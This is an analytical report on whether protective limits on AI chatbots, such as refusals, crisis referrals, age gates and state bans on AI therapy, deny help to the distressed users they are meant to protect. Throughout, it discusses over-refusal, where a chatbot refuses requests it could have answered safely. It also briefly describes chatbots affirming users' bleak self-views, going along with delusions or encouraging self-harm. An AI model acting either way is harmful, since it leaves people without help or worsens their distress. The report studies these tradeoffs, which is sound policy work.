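# When Protective Limits on AI Deny Help to the People They Protect: Mental-Health Support, Medical Advice and Crisis Use

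## Which AI uses are restricted, by whom and how

People ask AI chatbots whether a lump is dangerous, how to get through a panic attack, and whether there is any point in going on living. Companies limit how their chatbots answer questions about illness and distress, and since 2025 several American states have added legal limits. In this report, a restriction is any such limit that exists to protect users, whether it is a model's refusal to help, a product rule such as an age gate, or a statute.

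A restriction's target risk is the harm it is meant to reduce, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user or talking someone with chest pain out of going to hospital. A restriction can also create another harm or leave one in place, which is called a countervailing risk. Much of the dispute concerns one such harm, the forgone benefit, which is an improvement that a person would have had from the AI but doesn't get because of the restriction. When lowering the target risk raises a countervailing risk, whoever sets the limit faces a risk-risk tradeoff. The size of the benefit or harm depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen to the same person without the AI. Because baselines differ, a restriction that does no harm to someone who sees a therapist every week may do considerable harm to someone on a six-month waiting list.

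The systems also differ in type. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, built for any task, and people turn to them for support largely because they already have them open. Purpose-built chatbots are ones their makers designed and tested for mental-health or medical use, such as Wysa, a commercial app, and Therabot, which Dartmouth College researchers developed. StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* describes a further type, companion chatbots, as systems that simulate human-like relationships and provide emotional support. A product's name doesn't reliably show its type. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists Therabot and Wysa alongside TherapistGPT as "AI Therapists" available to Californians.

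### How many people ask

The best counts come from the companies, which can see the conversations but also have an interest in how the numbers look. OpenAI (2026) said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people at the product's size in late 2025, have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

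In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, McBain, Bozick, Diliberti and colleagues (2025) asked 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had used a chatbot for advice when sad, angry or nervous. About 13 per cent had, which would be some 5.4 million young people nationally. The survey dates from early 2025, so the share is probably higher now.

Padilla's office cites a Harvard Business Review report that ranks therapy and companionship among the most popular uses of ChatGPT, but *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified a large sample of actual messages and found that under 2 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. The two findings measure different things, and a small share of a very large number of messages can still come from a great many people. A restriction should be judged by the number of people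 it affects, which is large on any of these figures.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse or refer

A refusal is a reply in which the AI declines to engage with what the user asked or disclosed. A referral directs the user to a crisis line, a clinician or an emergency service. A chatbot often does both, for example by giving a crisis line's number and saying nothing more, but it can also give the number and continue the conversation.

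Most of this behaviour comes from training. A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. With only that training, it could continue a desperate message in almost any direction, so developers train it further. Human raters, or other models following a written policy, compare possible replies and mark the better one, and the training makes similar replies more likely. If declining to discuss lethal doses is the better reply under the policy, the model learns to decline.

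This training gives the model a tendency to refuse, which is looser than a rule. The tendency extends to messages that only resemble the training cases, such as a nurse's question about overdose thresholds or a novelist's question about a character's death. Refusing a request that the chatbot could have answered safely is called over-refusal. The model can also answer a dangerous request when the user phrases it in a way that resembles nothing in training.

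Companies add a second layer with classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that score a conversation for a particular danger, such as self-harm. A conversation that scores above a threshold set by the company triggers some action. Because the danger is rare among all users, even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15 per cent, 1,500 of every million users in a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 90 per cent of those people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. It would catch 1,350 people and miss 150. It would also flag about 9,985 people who showed no such signs, so nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be false. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the 1,500.

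How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response the company has chosen. The mildest is a banner with a crisis number above a conversation that otherwise continues. The software can also pass the conversation to a more careful model, as OpenAI began doing in 2025, or end it. Or it can replace the model's reply with a script, which is text that staff wrote in advance. Clinicians and lawyers can check every word of a script before anyone reads it, but everyone gets the same words, including the person who called the crisis line an hour ago and the person who lives in a country where the number does not work.

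Businesses that build products on someone else's model can also add their own instructions. A pharmacy, for example, may tell its chatbot to discuss opening hours but never symptoms. Users who meet a refusal and outside researchers usually cannot tell which of these layers produced it.

### Limits on who may use the product, and for how long

Other limits apply regardless of what a user types. An age gate keeps younger users out or gives them a narrower version of the product. The company may ask for a birth date, which is easy to falsify, or demand identity documents, which many people dislike handing over. It may also estimate age from behaviour, which will lead it to treat some adults as children. Session limits cap the time a user can spend on the product. Character.AI, a company whose companion chatbots play characters, used both in the autumn of 2025, when it announced that it would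 end open-ended chat for users under 18 and capped their daily use in the weeks before the change.

Companies also restrict AI use through their terms of use. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services to give tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Such a clause binds the businesses and people who use the model, but it does not by itself change how the model answers someone seeking medical advice.

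Legislators have also begun to consider product limits. AB 1988, a 2026 California bill by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, addressed what its title calls "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots. Didi Hirsch, a mental-health provider, sponsored the bill, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses the state's therapists and social workers, supported it.

### The Illinois act and the states with similar laws

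The best-known ban, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, took effect on 1 August 2025. Its two operative parts apply to different people.

One part of the Illinois act bars any individual or company from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy or psychotherapy to the public in the state, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy by its purpose, as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health.

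The other part applies to licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary work such as keeping records. If AI handles a recorded or transcribed session, the client must have given specific written consent, and clicking through general terms of use does not count. Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or draw up treatment plans without their review and approval. They also may not let AI interact directly with clients in any "therapeutic communication", a term that covers "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" offered in response to distress in a clinical or professional setting.

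Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) sets the amount after a hearing, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The act penalizes whoever provides or offers the service, but not people who seek it.

The ban has three exemptions. The first is religious counselling that is explicitly faith-based and not presented as clinical care. The second is peer support, which the act defines as encouragement and guidance from individuals with lived experience of mental illness or addiction. The third is self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy. According to the purpose clause, the legislature wanted to protect people from unqualified providers while leaving them free to seek support from their community or church, so the act leaves room for unlicensed help. An untrained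 volunteer or a pastor may support a distressed stranger in Illinois, but a chatbot cannot qualify under the religious or peer-support exemption because both definitions require a human being.

The act's effect on general-purpose chatbots is much less clear. OpenAI does not advertise ChatGPT as a therapist and could argue that a supportive reply to a sad user is closer to a self-help resource than to a therapy service. A regulator could answer that a reply meant to improve someone's mental health fits the definition of therapy, whatever the company calls it. If OpenAI's reading holds, the act would restrict purpose-built systems the most. A clinic could not let a tested chatbot talk with its patients between appointments, even with a therapist reading every exchange, while the same patients could go home and talk to a general-purpose chatbot that no clinician supervises.

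The stated aims of Illinois's law on AI therapy go beyond safety. IDFPR's press release, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), gives protecting patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" as the main aim. It adds that the law protects vulnerable children and the jobs of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers. The act's purpose clause mentions neither jobs nor children. The ban is therefore weaker evidence that AI therapy is dangerous than it would be if safety had been the only motive. But an interest in jobs does not make the safety argument wrong, and licensing laws for human therapists have always served both purposes.

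Other states have followed, though Nevada acted slightly earlier. Trackers counted six or seven states with bans in late 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The totals differ partly because "ban" can mean forbidding the service, as Illinois does, or forbidding a company to claim that its software is a therapist. Nevada's AB 406 of 2025 restricts both systems that a company has specifically programmed to deliver mental-health care and any representation that an AI system can deliver it. A law that forbids only such claims still lets people talk to a chatbot about their mental health. Utah instead permits mental-health chatbots on conditions.

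### California's duty to refer, and its laws on minors

California is not on Ruder's list, but it has legislated more on this subject than any of those states. On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on companion chatbots and vetoed another. Both bills followed reports and lawsuits about young users who had come to harm.

SB 243, the bill that became law, relies on disclosure and referral. Operators must remind users that they are talking to a chatbot, and for minors the reminder must appear every three hours. According to Briefly's news report *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*, they must also maintain a protocol to prevent self-harm content and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The duty to refer does not require a chatbot to end the conversation, so a company could comply by giving the crisis service's number and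 letting the conversation continue. A cautious legal department may well prefer to end it.

AB 1064, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have gone much further. According to *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff*, in Tech Policy Press, it would have barred companies from offering an AI companion to children unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. Newsom wrote that he supported the goal. Newsday quoted his objection that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products.

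The bill's wording could plausibly lead to that outcome. Developers can make bad replies rare, but a language model can produce an unlimited variety of text, and it is hard to see how anyone would show that a given reply is not foreseeable. A company facing that standard might find it cheapest to shut out everyone under 18. Supporters of the bill could reply that this is the right result until companies can meet the standard. Newsom's message warned of wrongful restriction, which is blocking a use that does more good than harm. Child-safety advocates feared wrongful permission, which is allowing a use that does more harm than good.

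Tech Policy Press gave a less flattering account of the veto, describing Governor Newsom as largely siding with technology groups that had lobbied hard. Axios, in *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), noted that it was unclear what changes would have satisfied him. It also reported critics' complaint that the bill, by requiring factually accurate answers, would have made companies and regulators the judges of fact. Newsom promised to develop a new bill on children and AI the following year, based on the framework of SB 243.

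In September 2026 he signed a group of child-safety bills, which the law firm WilmerHale summarises in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). SB 1119 adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires operators to undergo independent child-safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale notes that this right is unusual, since the session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to state agencies and the attorney general. AB 1709 bans addictive features for users under 16 on the platforms it covers and sets up an advisory commission on online safety. AB 226 replaces the state's code on children's data with a stricter one.

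SB 1119 keeps chatbots available to minors and makes operators liable for harm. Its text avoids the total ban Newsom had warned of, but companies that fear lawsuits may still restrict use themselves by having their chatbots refuse more often or by raising their age limits.

### SB 903, the therapy bill that California did not enact

The fate of SB 903 is harder to interpret. Senator Steve Padilla, who also wrote SB 243, introduced it in January 2026. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show how it changed. At first, in almost the same words as the Illinois rule, it would have barred anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. By April the ban on offering therapy was gone, and the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026)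 describes a bill about how licensed professionals use AI.

Later amendments widened it again. The version that reached the governor would have banned advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy provided by a companion chatbot. Businesses that provide or facilitate psychotherapy could have used AI only for administrative or supplementary support, and would have needed informed consent before using it to transcribe a session or screen someone for the need for therapy. AI could not have made therapeutic decisions or detected emotions without a licensed professional's review and approval. The Illinois rule is stricter and forbids emotion detection outright. In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the physician Azra Bihorac gives the example of a mental-health questionnaire, which software could have scored, although interpreting the score would have required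 professional judgement.

Padilla's office called the bill a ban on dangerous therapy bots. Jefferson Public Radio, in *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session* (2026), described it as a ban on advertising chatbots as psychotherapy, which is closer to the final text on companion chatbots. Supporters cited clinicians' worries that chatbots miss tone and other subtle cues, recommend the wrong treatment and lead users to rely on them too much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 903* (2026), added that companion chatbots that claimed to give therapeutic advice had in some cases led to tragic outcomes.

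The same documents also supply the premise of the opposing argument. The committee attributes the use of AI for mental-health problems partly to an overburdened care system, and Padilla's office reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers for the number of patients. If people use chatbots because they cannot find a therapist, limits on chatbots do not make therapists easier to find. The California Behavioral Health Association, a co-sponsor, saw no conflict and argued that clear standards would expand access to tools that complement trained professionals. The other sponsors were the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. As in Illinois, the people with the most clinical knowledge of the problem were also those whom therapy software might replace. The state's licensing board,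 the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, took a position of "support if amended" in its *Bill Analysis* (2026) of the July text.

LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 on 30 August and the Senate 40 to 0 the next day, though Padilla's office gave the Assembly vote as 71 to 4. Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. LegiScan's entry gives no reason for the veto, and his objection to AB 1064 cannot be assumed to apply, because that bill would have decided whether minors could use companion chatbots at all, while SB 903 had no age limit and concerned what businesses could sell as psychotherapy and what they could hand over to software.

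On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, a bill on protection for clinicians who override the advice of clinical software, and signed AB 1979, a bill on AI in health care sponsored by the California Nurses Association. According to Bihorac, professional judgement stays with the clinician, but clinicians who disagree with an algorithm did not get the protection the vetoed bill would have offered. For someone looking for help with depression, the practical difference between the states is fairly narrow. A company that sells a therapy chatbot risks a fine in Illinois under a rule that California does not have, but a general-purpose chatbot will answer in both states, within any limits its maker has set.

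## The argument that a protective restriction carries its own risk

When Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he warned that a bill to protect children from companion chatbots might deny them the chatbots altogether. Regulators of cars, pesticides and medicines have heard similar arguments for decades. The standard account is *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), edited by the risk analyst John D. Graham and the lawyer Jonathan Baert Wiener. The terms "target risk" and "countervailing risk" come from this book.

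*What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, describes several of its case studies. American fuel-economy rules pushed carmakers towards smaller cars, which Graham found raised people's risk of dying in a crash. Putting less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer, but the extra waterborne disease would probably outweigh that benefit. Eating fish instead of fattier food exposes people to contaminants that can cause cancer, but for most people that risk is minute compared with the protection against heart disease.

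### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same type as the target risk and whether it affects the same people. The chatbot cases in the table are invented to illustrate their terms for the four combinations.

| Term | Type of harm | Who bears it | Chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same people | To prevent suicides, a company makes its chatbot end any conversation about suicidal thoughts. A user who would have calmed down by talking attempts suicide. |
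| Risk substitution | Different | Same people | To prevent emotional dependence, a company caps daily use. The cap cuts off a user in the middle of a panic attack. |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different people | To keep lethal doses from suicidal users, a chatbot refuses all questions about overdoses. A parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets loses time, and the poisoning gets worse. |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different people | To keep children off a companion chatbot, a company demands identity documents from everyone. Thieves steal the documents of adult users. |

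A restriction hurts the people it exists to protect only in an offset or a substitution. An age gate that exposes adults to identity theft does real harm, but it may still protect children very well. An offset is the easiest of the four to assess, because the restriction causes the same kind of harm it prevents. The cap on daily use involves two different harms, so somebody has to decide how many untreated panic attacks are as bad as one case of dependence.

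Whether a risk created by a safety measure counts as an offset or a transfer can depend on how one describes the people affected. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites American government figures on airbags from 1997. Driver-side airbags had by then saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, which is an offset. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is also an offset if the population is "passengers", but Wiener describes the passenger airbag as a device that saved adults and killed children. On that description, it transferred a risk from adults to children.

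### Who "the same users" are

The claim that a chatbot restriction hurts "the same users" it protects has the same ambiguity. It may mean that one person is both protected and deprived. For example, a woman might talk to a chatbot most nights for a year. The chatbot agrees too readily with her bleak view of herself, which makes her worse over the months, but on two nights it talks her out of taking an overdose. If the company stops the chatbot from discussing suicide, she is spared the gradual harm but loses the help that stopped her from overdosing. It may be hard to find out whether that is good for her, but both the gain and the loss are hers, so she could reasonably ask to weigh them herself.

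The claim may also mean that a restriction protects some members of a group but leaves others worse off. Suppose two men send a chatbot the same despairing message late at night. One is losing touch with reality, and the chatbot would have gone along with his delusions. The other is lonely but lucid, and an hour's conversation would have helped him through the night. The company can't tell them apart, so its chatbot refuses both. The refusal protects the first man but only deprives the second of help. Plenty of health regulation has similar effects, so the second man's objection doesn't by itself rule out the restriction, but it concerns fairness as well as the total amount of harm.

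A defender of the restriction could answer that neither man knew beforehand which of the two he would be. This answer works only if, as far as anyone can predict, every user faces the same odds. The restriction would then be a gamble taken on behalf of each user, much like the woman's case. But the odds predictably differ, because a refusal does the most harm to the people with the least other care.

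The ambiguity also affects the evidence, because an average can hide both benefit and harm. Suppose a trial gives 1,000 distressed people a chatbot and finds no average effect. The chatbot may have done nothing for anyone, or it may have helped 50 people and harmed 50 others to the same degree. Blocking it would make no difference in the first case, but in the second it would spare 50 people harm and deny 50 others help.

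### The argument, premise by premise

In its full form the risk-risk argument against a restriction has four premises:

1. The restriction lowers a target risk.
2. It also takes help from people in the protected group, or adds harm to them.
3. That loss counts on the same scale as the gain.
4. The loss is at least as large as the gain.

If all four are true, the restriction fails at its purpose because it leaves the people it was meant to protect no better off.

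The premise that the restriction lowers the risk it targets is granted for the sake of argument. A critic might doubt, for instance, that reciting a crisis line's number prevents any suicides. If it prevents none, the restriction fails because it has no benefit to weigh against its own risk.

Whether a restriction leaves users worse off depends on their alternatives. In his 1998 article, Wiener discusses asbestos removal, which critics attacked for endangering the workers who did it. He notes that the relevant figure is the extra danger compared with the jobs those workers would otherwise have had. Similarly, someone whom a chatbot refuses loses nothing if they call a friend who helps just as much.

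One objection to the claim about a common scale is that a company is more responsible for a death its chatbot encouraged than for one it failed to prevent, a view that needs separate discussion. Another is that the harms are too different to compare. Esty dismisses this second objection, pointing out that people manage to choose between an ice cream and a newspaper. The objection fails against an offset, where the harms being compared are both suicides. It is stronger against a substitution, where the harms differ in kind. The charge that a restriction fails "by its own aim" also needs care there. A cap on daily use may well reduce dependence, as intended, while leaving panic attacks untreated. The charge is then correct only if the real aim was the user's wellbeing, though most lawmakers would probably say that it was.

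The premise about size is the hardest to establish. Driver-side airbags meet the other three conditions because they lowered the risk of death, they killed some of the drivers they were meant to protect, and both effects are measured in lives. But they saved about 79 people for every one they killed. Wiener, who had every reason to stress side effects, wrote that risk regulation over the previous three decades had almost surely helped more than it hurt, and that some claims about risk tradeoffs were "no doubt exaggerated". That record concerns cars and chemicals and may be a poor guide to conversations with software, but it does not support a general presumption that protective rules backfire.

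### The weaker conclusion

Without the premise about size, the argument still supports the more modest conclusion that a restriction needs to be justified by comparing how many people would be harmed with it and without it. A lawmaker who wants to ban therapy chatbots can't make the case with only a death to which a chatbot contributed. Opponents of the ban also have to make this comparison, and can't rely only on an account from someone a chatbot helped.

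A fair comparison also has to include a restriction's beneficial side effects. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, stresses that a full analysis counts these "co-benefits" along with countervailing harms. Teenagers who lose access to a companion chatbot, for example, may sleep more or tell a parent what they had been telling the software. An analyst who looks only for harmful side effects will be biased against restriction.

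Graham and Wiener thought that regulators often neglect this comparison, for reasons that Esty finds convincing. The people who bear a countervailing risk are often scattered or fall outside the regulator's remit. Recent, visible disasters also drive policy more than slow harms do. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, caused far more outrage than the well-documented damage from burning coal. Deaths linked to chatbots are likely to produce the same imbalance. Parents whose teenager dies after months of conversation with a chatbot may find the transcript and sue. If a teenager dies after a chatbot refused to talk, the transcript is a few lines long and contains nothing shocking, and nobody can know what effect a longer conversation would have had.

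Esty reports that environmentalists in the 1990s suspected risk analysis was a covert way to deregulate. The suspicion was reasonable, because one set of proposals in Congress would have required an analysis with 23 criteria for any rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million. The legal scholar Donald Hornstein argued that technical procedures favour whoever can keep paying for scientists, economists and lawyers. Esty replies that officials who refuse to compare risks still choose between them, only less openly. This is true, but the worry remains for AI, because the companies subject to a restriction also hold most of the records that a comparison would need. Wiener's 1998 article offers a sensible limit on how much analysis to do. Analysis has drawbacks of its own, including delay, and he wants regulators to minimise these together with the harm from errors that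 analysis would have prevented. By that standard, a narrow restriction that imposes little burden needs much less study than a ban.

### Precaution as a reason not to compare

Supporters of restriction might reject the demand for comparison and say that it is better to be safe than sorry. The precautionary principle, which environmental treaties have made famous, is the formal version of this idea. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, separates weak versions from strong ones. Under the weak versions, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat, and Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to them. He defines the strong version as requiring strict controls on any scientifically plausible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

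He objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk to health and is therefore forbidden. Slow, strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The strong principle would require a ban on chatbots that discuss suicide, because one might encourage someone to attempt it, but it would also forbid the ban, because the ban might cut someone off from their only confidant.

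Sunstein argues that people nevertheless feel guided by the principle because they notice the risks that come easily to mind and overlook the side effects of regulation. They also mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, a tendency called loss aversion. Loss aversion affects people differently with chatbots because they disagree about what the status quo is. To a legislator, the chatbot is new, and any benefit from it is a gain that society can do without. A 17-year-old who had talked to the same Character.AI character every day for a year would have felt the company's 2025 ban on open-ended chat as a loss.

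Sunstein's objection applies to fewer restrictions than it may seem to. Neither California's SB 243, which requires referral to a crisis service, nor a company's decision to withhold information about lethal doses depends on a strong precautionary principle. AB 1064, with its test of foreseeable harm, came closer to depending on one, but its supporters could still point to reports of actual harm and not just its possibility.

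In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel accepts that some popular defences of the principle fail, but he thinks it can survive the objection. One failed defence applies the principle only when the evidence of danger passes a fixed threshold. If the evidence about the precaution's own side effects also passes that threshold, the principle recommends both for and against the precaution. Steel's solution is a more exact account of proportionality. Each version of the principle specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version used to justify it does not also recommend against it. It must also be efficient, meaning that less costly precautions are preferred among those that are consistent.

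The version "if a practice might contribute to a user's suicide, prohibit it" prohibits chatbots from discussing suicidal feelings. But refusing to discuss them might also contribute to a suicide, so this version prohibits the refusal too, and the ban fails Steel's test of consistency. A version that requires more evidence could give a different result: "if there is good evidence that a practice contributes to suicides, replace it with a safer one". If there is good evidence that describing methods to people who have declared an intention to die contributes to suicides, and no comparable evidence against withholding the methods, then withholding them is consistent. If the chatbot can withhold them and keep talking, and this prevents the harm just as well as ending the conversation, efficiency favours continuing.

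Steel's account therefore permits some chatbot restrictions and rules out others, which the strong principle cannot do. Its weakness here is the level of evidence it requires. Lawsuits produce detailed records of harmful conversations, but there is hardly any record of the benefits people miss because of a restriction. Under a rule that demands good evidence, a restriction may therefore count as consistent merely because nobody has studied the harm it does.

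Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, defends precaution within narrower limits. He starts from the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. In Steel's summary, Gardiner would apply it only when four conditions hold:

- nothing is known about the probabilities of the outcomes;
- the precaution is certain to avert catastrophe;
- it costs very little;
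- every alternative might end in catastrophe.

A general ban on emotional support from chatbots doesn't meet these conditions. It couldn't guarantee that a user will not die by suicide, and the risk-risk argument disputes that it would do little harm. Withholding information about suicide methods from someone in crisis comes closer because it does less harm, but it still can't guarantee that the person will survive. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Rival decision rules would also recommend a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe and does almost no harm, and Gardiner's rule gives little help once the harm is serious.

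### A precedent: the antidepressant warnings

Researchers have argued for two decades about whether a warning meant to protect young people taking antidepressants backfired. In the early 2000s, regulators reviewed trials of the drugs in children and adolescents. According to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*, the trials suggested that suicidal thinking and behaviour were about twice as common on the drugs as on a placebo, though no participant died by suicide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a first warning in October 2003. It announced a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, in 2004 and required it on labels from January 2005. In May 2007, it extended the boxed warning to adults up to the age of 24. The Hospitalist reported in 2024 that this version was still in force.

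The FDA issued its warning about antidepressants so that doctors would watch young patients more closely for suicidal thoughts. Healio's *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024) reports that Stephen Soumerai of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues suspect the warning instead frightened doctors and patients away from treatment. If so, the result was a risk offset, because a measure meant to reduce suicidal behaviour among depressed young people also increased the risk of it in the same group. The parallel with chatbots is imperfect, since the warning left the drugs on sale and antidepressants had been through clinical trials before doctors prescribed them, while general-purpose chatbots did not go through such trials before people used them for support.

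Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings*, used the records of 11 American health plans to compare trends before and after the warnings. In this design, called an interrupted time series, researchers project the earlier trend forward and check whether the actual figures depart from it when the policy changes. This helps them avoid mistaking a gradual change that was already under way for an effect of the policy, but they could still mistake the effect of another event at the same time for one. Older adults, whom the warnings did not target, served as a comparison group.

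PsychiatryOnline's *Are FDA Antidepressant Warnings Linked to Rise in Youth Suicides?* (2014) reported that antidepressant use among adolescents fell 31 per cent below the projected level. Poisonings with psychotropic drugs, which Lu and colleagues used as a proxy for suicide attempts, rose 21.7 per cent. Poisonings did not change significantly among older adults, and completed suicides did not change in any age group.

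The absolute numbers are much smaller than the percentages suggest. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental-health research, reports that poisonings among young adults rose by 0.004 percentage points, or four per 100,000 people. Prescriptions in the same group fell by 1.22 percentage points, or about 1,220 per 100,000. Even if the warnings caused all the extra poisonings, there were roughly 300 fewer prescriptions for each one. The poisonings still matter, but these figures mean that most young people who went without the drugs were not harmed in this way.

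The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014) summarises the seven critical letters that followed. Most of the criticism concerned the proxy. Mark Olfson and Michael Schoenbaum doubted that anyone had validated it. Peter Gøtzsche argued that people on these antidepressants who attempt suicide tend to use violent methods such as hanging, which a count of poisonings would miss.

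Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014), in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum*, conceded that psychotropic poisonings were an imperfect proxy for suicide attempts. They had checked the proxy in three health systems with better records, where these poisonings accounted for only about 30 to 60 per cent of suicide attempts, and between 62 and 80 per cent of the poisonings among adolescents were deliberate. They argued that a measure that misses many attempts makes a real change harder to detect but does not create a false one. That is right as long as the share it misses stays the same. The warnings might have altered that share by changing which drugs families kept at home, although having fewer antidepressants there should, if anything, have led to fewer overdoses on them.

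Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael raised a more damaging objection. In a response that 1boringoldman (2014) reposted in *its origin…*, they looked at national data and found no increase in youth suicide attempts after the warnings. Lu and colleagues had cited a paper by two of these critics to validate their proxy, but the critics thought the unusual proxy explained the result better than any real change in behaviour. Lu and colleagues replied that one national series seemed to show spikes in self-harm in 2004 and 2005, but that they could not draw firm conclusions without a longer baseline. National data cover many more people than 11 health plans do, so a large nationwide effect should have been visible in them, though a small one might not have been.

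Lu and colleagues also pointed out that even if a drug raises the risk of suicide attempts, a warning about the drug will not necessarily lower that risk, because the outcome depends on how doctors and patients respond. By the same reasoning, proof that chatbots sometimes harm suicidal users would not show that making chatbots refuse to help them saves lives.

A decade later, *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel et al., 2024) reviewed 34 studies and kept the 11 whose designs met its criteria for reducing bias. Several showed substantial falls in mental-health care after the warnings, followed by marked increases in psychotropic poisonings and suicide deaths. Only one study had measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. The reviewers urged caution about that result because it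 rests on so little research, HMP Global Learning Network reported. They concluded that the FDA should reconsider the warnings.

The review strengthens the case that young people received less treatment, because several studies agree. It adds less support for the causal claim about suicide. Soumerai and Lu worked on both the 2014 study and the review, so the review is not an independent check. Selecting better-designed studies also does not correct for a weak proxy in those studies. The review's finding on deaths fits poorly with the 2014 study, which found no change in completed suicides.

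Defenders of the warning dispute even the claim that it left patients worse off. *Duty to Warn*, a 2020 article, cites research finding that young people newly diagnosed with depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy after the warning. It presents the fall in prescriptions as a sign that doctors were taking proper care, and adds that antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, had reported no compensating increase in other treatment for young people. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, argue that opponents of the warning misused ecological studies. Such studies compare rates across whole populations, so they cannot show whether the people who stopped taking the drugs were the ones who came to harm.

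Much of this disagreement is about what patients did after they or their doctors decided against the drugs. Some moved to psychotherapy and others apparently got no treatment, and the warning's overall effect depends heavily on how many patients were in each group. Researchers could at least look for the answer in insurance records, which list the same person's prescriptions, therapy sessions and hospital visits. When a chatbot refuses to help someone, no such record routinely links the refusal to what the person does next.

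## What people do when the chatbot is not available

When a chatbot refuses to help, a person may reach a therapist, call a crisis line or a friend, search the web, find a chatbot with fewer safeguards, or do nothing. Judging whether the restriction helped or hurt requires choosing one of these as the baseline.

### One user and six alternatives

Maya, a hypothetical 24-year-old, has a panic attack at one in the morning after a row with her boyfriend. She would rate her distress at 8 out of 10. An hour with a chatbot would bring it down to 5 by breakfast, but the chatbot refuses to talk about the panic attack. The numbers in this example are invented.

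| What Maya does instead | Distress at breakfast | Effect of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches her therapist | 2 | 3 points better |
| Calls a crisis line | 3 | 2 points better |
| Rings a friend | 3 | 2 points better |
| Searches her symptoms on the web | 6 | 1 point worse |
| Does nothing | 7 | 2 points worse |
| Finds a less careful chatbot | 9 | 4 points worse |

The chatbot is equally good in every row, but the refusal helps Maya in three rows and hurts her in the other three. The table also shows why a before-and-after comparison overstates the chatbot's benefit. Maya's distress would fall by 3 points with the chatbot, but it would have fallen by 1 point overnight without any help, so only 2 points of the drop are due to the chatbot.

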